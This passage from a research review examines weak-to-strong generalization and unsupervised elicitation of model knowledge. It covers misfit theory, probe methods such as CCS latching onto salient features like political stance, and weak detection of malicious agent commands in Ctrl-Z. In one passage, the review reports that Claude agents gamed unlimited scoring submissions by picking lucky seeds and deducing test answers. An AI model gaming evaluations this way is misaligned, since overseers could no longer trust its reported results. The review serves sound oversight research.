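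The student can express the correct answer here and still loses by disagreeing with its supervisor. This is consistent with the misfit theorem, which measures errors on the same mix of inputs that the student trained on. If the test also has a share of 0.1, so that *t* = *b*, the supervisor's error is 3.8 and the student's is still 2.8. The student always gains when *t* = *b*. The guarantee fails only when the test mix differs from the training mix. This is a serious limitation for harder tasks, because a student might train mostly on routine cases, improve on its supervisor there, and then do worse than the supervisor on a test with a much larger share of difficult ones.

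Liu and colleagues found the same dependence on the mix of cases in image classification, using frozen pretrained models and four datasets where the background or another irrelevant feature usually predicted the label. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from very unbalanced data, students gained if their own data was equally unbalanced, but the gain shrank as the researchers added more cases that broke the usual pattern. Collecting more hard examples can therefore reduce the student's gain if the supervisor never learned to label them.

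Retraining the student on the labels it was most confident about, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced, keeping only those labels tended to remove unusual cases, which made the student's data more like the supervisor's.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers relied on

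The largest recent gains come from an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, in which AI agents raised PGR on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked separately and shared findings through a forum. The tests combined data like the student's training data with data from other sources. For code, the student trained on labels for easy to medium problems, and some test problems were rated medium-hard to very hard.

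Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. They draw on different sources of information:

| Method | PGR on chat preferences | How it decides what to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 0.93 | Whether the student's judgements stay the same when the two replies swap places |
| Error estimation | 0.78 | The untrained student's own preferences, combined with an estimate of how often the supervisor is wrong |
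| Overlap density | 0.75 | Whether the student's internal representations predict the weak label, and whether similar examples share it |
| Confident examples first | 0.68 | How confident the supervisor is |
| Learnability | 0.62 | How much the student's loss on an example falls during training |

Elicitation best describes the two most successful methods in the table. Consistency search looks in the student's activations for a direction that gives opposite answers when the replies swap places. The weak labels show which end of that direction means "better", and training gives more weight to examples where the weak labels and the student agree. The method then tries small random changes to the student and repeatedly shifts it towards those that make its judgements more confident and consistent. Error estimation also starts from the student's existing preferences, which it uses to correct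 the labels.

Overlap density and learnability are closer to the misfit explanation. Both treat a label as less reliable if it is hard for the student to predict or learn. This should remove scattered mistakes, but not mistakes that follow a simple pattern. Training on confident examples first is different again, because it aims to teach the student the reliable pattern before it is trained on most of the mistakes. All five methods try to stop the student from copying its supervisor, so their success suggests that copying was hurting its performance.

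The scores on chat preferences may also be too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to select lucky random seeds or work out individual test answers. The researchers therefore tested two of the methods on mathematics and code, adjusting only their settings. The best method's PGR stayed about as high on mathematics but roughly halved on code, while the other method worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues say the second method failed because it relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code.

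The elicitation explanation would predict this, since a method that draws on the student's knowledge should fail where the student knows too little. But these scores combine the harder problems with the rest, so they don't show how much of the gap the methods closed on very hard code.

In the failed test on Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by an insignificant 0.5 points. Wen and colleagues identify the method tested as error estimation, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes it as the best method. The researchers asked the model only for a one-word choice between two replies, without letting it reason first. This way of drawing out the model's knowledge failed, but the model may still have had the knowledge.

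## What each explanation predicts for tasks that pretraining did not cover

Even the students that struggled with hard chess puzzles had many chess games in their pretraining data. People may eventually have to supervise a model on work that no human text shows done well, such as checking software that no reviewer can follow. Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and that situation, pretraining leakage and imitation saliency, and they suspect that both make their results look too good.

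### What the students had read

Pretraining leakage means that the student's pretraining text already contained human-level answers to tasks like those in the test. Online forums, for example, are full of science questions with answers, so a student can often get a question right by predicting what a knowledgeable person would write. A superhuman model can't have learned its best abilities this way, because nobody has written the answers down. Burns and colleagues expect such a model to learn them through reinforcement learning or by working out the structure of its data. They call these abilities latent and think that latent abilities may be harder to bring out.

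This is one reason they prefer finetuning to prompting. A prompt with a few examples tends to make the model continue the text as a person might, while finetuning tends to make it output what it has learned, however it learned it.

Keeping memorised questions out of the test doesn't remove this kind of leakage. Wen and colleagues made sure that models couldn't solve their datasets simply by memorising pretraining data, but pretraining text still thoroughly covers the skills of mathematics, coding and judging chat replies.

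### How well the student can predict its supervisor

Imitation salience is how easily a student can predict its supervisor's answers. The student models in OpenAI's experiments had no particular reason to learn how a small language model makes mistakes. Future models will have had far more practice predicting people, including their mistakes.

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. In that calculation, each label from a supervisor who is right 80% of the time multiplied the odds in favour of an exact copy by about 1.65, but the copy started out extremely improbable. Suppose instead that the student already has a good model of human opinion, and that the odds against using it start at a million to one. About 28 labels would then make the odds even. If the student could predict only 95% of the supervisor's labels, it would take about 46.

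Finetuning isn't literally Bayesian, so these numbers only illustrate how large the difference is. In the extreme case, an experiment that put the weak label in the prompt, the gain almost disappeared. Burns and colleagues also failed to improve results by restraining the student, for instance with larger penalties on its weights, but they note that this finding may not carry over. Their students were already bad at imitating weak labels, so there was less imitation to prevent.

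### Three predictions

According to the elicitation explanation, success on a novel task depends on whether the student already has the ability in latent form. For example, a model may have learned through trial and error to recognise a kind of security flaw that nobody has described. Weak labels might still select the feature that detects it. If the model has no such feature, it can learn only what the labels contain.

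A new concept is less of a problem than a missing ability. A model that can read documents can sort them by a rule an office made up last week, once it has identified the rule. In the experiment with poems about the sun, the model couldn't identify the rule because it had no labels. Even poor labels should help a model identify a new rule, provided the mistakes don't point to some other rule.

The theories that support elicitation don't establish how much pretraining has to cover. Awano and Suzuki's theorem doesn't apply to targets outside the region that pretraining has identified. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified version of pretraining may not capture how large modern models learn, and they leave tests on mathematics and code to future work.

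The misfit explanation doesn't guarantee a gain on novel tasks. In Li and Cai's formula, any part of the correct answer that the student can't express reduces its gain. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.40, and the student can't express 0.30 of it. On a familiar task, the student might also be unable to express 0.05 of the correct answer, so it gains 0.25. If the part of the correct answer it can't express rises to 0.35 on a novel task, the student does worse than its supervisor by 0.05.

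Imitation salience reduces the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't express. If that part falls to zero, the student can at best match the supervisor, even if it can express the correct answer perfectly. Early stopping or scarce labels might still help, but a student that can easily predict human mistakes would learn them too quickly for either to help much.

The copying explanation predicts human-level answers from a superhuman model, which would become Christiano, Cotra and Xu's "human simulator".

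All three explanations allow for failure on novel tasks. They differ most when the student has a latent ability and can also easily predict its supervisor's mistakes. The strong version of elicitation predicts a large gain in that case, while misfit and copying predict little or none.

### AlexNet and students that had never seen a label

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment designed to avoid pretraining leakage. The supervisor was the image classifier AlexNet, and the task was to classify ImageNet photographs. The students were a ResNet-50 network and a more capable model, the transformer ViT-B/8. Both were pretrained with DINO, which learns from images without labels, so neither had seen a classification label in pretraining. Neither could be prompted for an answer.

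AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The researchers froze each student, trained a linear layer on AlexNet's labels, and tested it on another 10,000 photographs.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student's accuracy | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Strong ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Gain over AlexNet | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

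Both students outperformed AlexNet, so a weak supervisor can bring out knowledge that the student never saw expressed as answers. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't require pretraining leakage.

The more capable student gained more points but recovered less of its gap. Its accuracy was 11.2 points higher than the other student's when both were trained on correct labels, but only 3.5 points higher when both were trained on AlexNet's labels. AlexNet's labels therefore brought out less than a third of the additional ability that correct labels did.

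Several things could explain this. AlexNet probably confuses similar categories in consistent ways, and richer features may help a student learn those confusions as well as the correct categories. There may also have been too few labels for even random mistakes to average out. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so 40,000 photographs provide about 40 per category, and AlexNet would label only about 23 of those correctly. The training also differed, with 20 passes over the data for ResNet-50 and five for ViT-B/8. Measuring how often each student agrees with AlexNet on the test photographs would help separate these possibilities.

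A large gap doesn't always mean a low PGR. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the gap for Jeon and colleagues' student was 19.6 points, slightly larger than the 18.3 points for ViT-B/8, and the student recovered 61% of it.

The experiment removes the labels from pretraining, but the task is still not very novel. DINO learned from ImageNet photographs, which people had collected to illustrate the categories in the test. A method that learns which pictures are alike will separate dogs from lorries, so the weak labels mostly named groups that the students could already distinguish. An invented category, such as photographs containing an odd number of objects, would be a much harder test. People can also classify most of these pictures, so the experiment shows latent knowledge but not superhuman knowledge. It also does not address imitation salience, because DINO gave the students no practice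 at predicting AlexNet's outputs.

### When another concept is more salient

Categories such as "dog" are probably among the most salient things in a photograph. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another concept is more salient than the one people want to elicit.

They didn't use a weak supervisor. Some of their methods used only unlabelled examples of the task, and others used correct labels for a much easier task. The models were pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, which had to judge claims true or false without writing out any reasoning. The experiments on salience used the version with 8 billion parameters.

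The prompting methods compare the probabilities of a positive and a negative answer. In each round of the "bootstrapped" version, the model labels some examples, and the researchers put those labels in its prompt before it labels more. This method uses less compute than Internal Coherence Maximization and often produces labels of similar accuracy.

The other methods use linear probes. Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, takes each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations for both. After subtracting the average activations of each group, it trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimise

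loss = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term of the loss is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second is lower when the probe is more confident. A probe that detects the truth perfectly has a loss of zero, and the method needs no labels to find such a probe.

A probe that detects something other than truth can also have a loss of zero. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours one of two answers. A probe that gives a probability of 1 to the professor's answer and 0 to the other is perfectly consistent and confident. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised methods seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent in the activations.

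Canavan and colleagues tested this with school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They picked one solution at random and gave it an irrelevant feature:

- In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
- In another, they added exclamation marks, question marks and full stops to the solution. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
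- In the last, they rewrote the solution in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

They then used two datasets in which the competing features occurred naturally. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labelled for factual correctness and political stance, which are uncorrelated in the dataset. When they asked the model whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers appropriately matched stance better than correctness. Nearly every method's answers still did so when they asked whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were the methods that combined many probes found by principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variation.

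Civil Comments is a dataset of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

Judging political facts is hard for a model of this size, which could explain its low accuracy on LIAR. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why its answers followed political stance, which it wasn't asked about, instead of being scattered.

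This casts doubt on the hope that a clear description is enough to bring out what a model knows. It doesn't refute the elicitation explanation of weak-to-strong generalization, because Canavan and colleagues tested no weak-to-strong methods and did no finetuning. They also didn't measure salience independently. They inferred that stance is more salient than correctness from the fact that their methods found stance, which is the circular reasoning that critics of salience object to.

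Weak labels could help the student choose the right concept here, depending on the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose half of the statements are true and half are left-wing, with no link between the two. If a supervisor is right 65% of the time and makes random mistakes, a student could match 65% of its labels by answering correctly, but only 50% by answering "true" to every left-wing statement and "false" to every right-wing one. Now suppose a partisan supervisor is always right about true left-wing statements and false right-wing ones, but right about only 30% of the others. It is also right 65% of the time overall, but a student could match 85% of its labels by answering based on political stance alone.

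Consistency search, the most successful method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, also starts from a CCS probe. It relies most on examples where the probe and the weak labels agree, which could strengthen the wrong concept if the supervisor is partisan.

### Rare dangers and questions with no answer

Unlabelled data can also contain far more of one answer than the other. If a developer wants to detect malicious code, nearly all the available code will be harmless, and nobody will know exactly how much is malicious. CCS seems particularly unsuited to such data. If every claim in the training data is correct, the "Yes" versions are all true and the "No" versions all false, so when CCS subtracts each group's average, it should remove much of the information about truth.

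On the maths problems, CCS and PCA got considerably worse when every training solution was correct. They did as well as on balanced data, or better, when every solution was incorrect, although the same argument predicts that they should get worse in that case too.

They did worse on Ctrl-Z, a more realistic task made up of sequences of ten computer commands. An AI agent had written some sequences to complete an ordinary job and others to download and run dummy malware. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method rated a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would give 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method got above 0.75.

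A probe trained on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 on Ctrl-Z with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Its training used no commands, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. A concept of truth learned from numbers can thus carry over to something as different as suspicious commands, but perhaps only in a sufficiently capable model.

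The accompanying post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that scores were low even on balanced data because of other salient features, such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so sorting by length would not separate them.

The remaining challenge is closest to the case where the student has no knowledge to bring out. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the political claims intermediate scores. To measure this, they calculated

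relative confidence = ½ · Var(maths) / Var(all)

where Var is the variance of a method's scores and "all" is an equal mixture of the two kinds of claim. If a method scores maths solutions +1 or −1 and every political claim 0, its relative confidence is 1, provided that the maths scores average 0. If it also scores the political claims +1 or −1 in equal numbers, relative confidence is 0.5. Some methods ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6.

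Some of them had learned to tell maths from politics, which the artificial mixture made easy. Bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. So when a model has no answer, these methods can still return a confident answer to a different question, and without correct labels nobody would notice.

### Two proposed remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried to combine unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods. Unsupervised methods can find concepts that are salient in the difficult data, and correct labels for easy examples can help rule out the unwanted ones. In the simplest version, they trained a probe to minimise a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the difficult data and the ordinary loss on the easy data.

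They also combined many probes into ensembles, hoping that at least one would detect the right concept. The ensembles used 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or PCA components. One version reversed any probe that disagreed with the rest of the ensemble on most examples, then weighted all probes equally. Another weighted each probe by how well it ranked the easy examples. A probe that ranked them correctly 90% of the time received about 55 times the weight of one that ranked them at chance level.

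Neither remedy was reliable. PCA ensembles resisted political stance on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. If most probes detect the same irrelevant feature, weighting them by agreement reinforces it. Easy examples help only if the unwanted concept gives the wrong answer on them too. They wouldn't rule out a human simulator, since people answer easy questions correctly.

### Abilities learned through reinforcement learning

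None of these experiments covers an ability that a language model learned by trial and error instead of from human text. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models such abilities, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes both positions. Some think that training with automatically checked answers only strengthens what pretraining provided, because a model that never produces a correct solution never receives a reward. Others point out that this training can substantially raise the chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts, which suggests that the model learns new ways to solve problems.

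The paper supports the second view, arguing that training improves the model at simple sub-tasks it can already solve, until it can combine them into chains of reasoning that the original model did not produce. This is plausible because improvements on each step compound. If a problem has ten independent steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem about 35% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the model could already perform each step. But the complete solution need not have appeared in the pretraining data, so pretraining leakage would be less of a concern.

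Other research suggests that weak feedback is poor at creating new abilities. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained several families of models with few examples, noisy rewards, or rewards that the models generated themselves. Success depended mainly on what the models had learned before reinforcement learning and on whether their written reasoning supported their answers. Models without this foundation quickly earned high rewards by memorising answers. Finetuning them on worked-out reasoning restored their ability to generalise. More pretraining on such material helped further but could not replace the finetuning. For tasks beyond human ability, people may be unable to write the reasoning that this finetuning requires.

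A small model can also pass on a skill that it gained through reinforcement learning. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers compared a small teacher before and after this training. The student wrote its own answers, and for each token, a word or part of a word, it received the reward

log(teacher's probability after training / teacher's probability before training)

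If training raised the teacher's probability for a token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. A stronger student might already give that token a probability of 0.7. Copying the teacher would lower this to 0.4, whereas the reward pushes it higher. The method improved stronger students, outperforming direct training for the same number of steps with far less computation. It can fail when the teacher's improvement isn't meaningful for the kind of text the student writes.

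This avoids copying the teacher's mistakes by transferring how the teacher changed instead of what it answers. But here the weak model is the one that learned its skill through reinforcement learning, which is the reverse of what Burns and colleagues had in mind. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained strong models on sequences of actions by weaker ones in interactive environments, including failed attempts. This extends weak-to-strong training beyond yes/no questions, but it doesn't test whether weak supervision can bring out a skill that the student first learned through reinforcement learning.

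No experiment of that kind appears to have been published yet. A convincing one would also need a supervisor whose mistakes the student can easily predict, because otherwise it would remove pretraining leakage without testing imitation salience.
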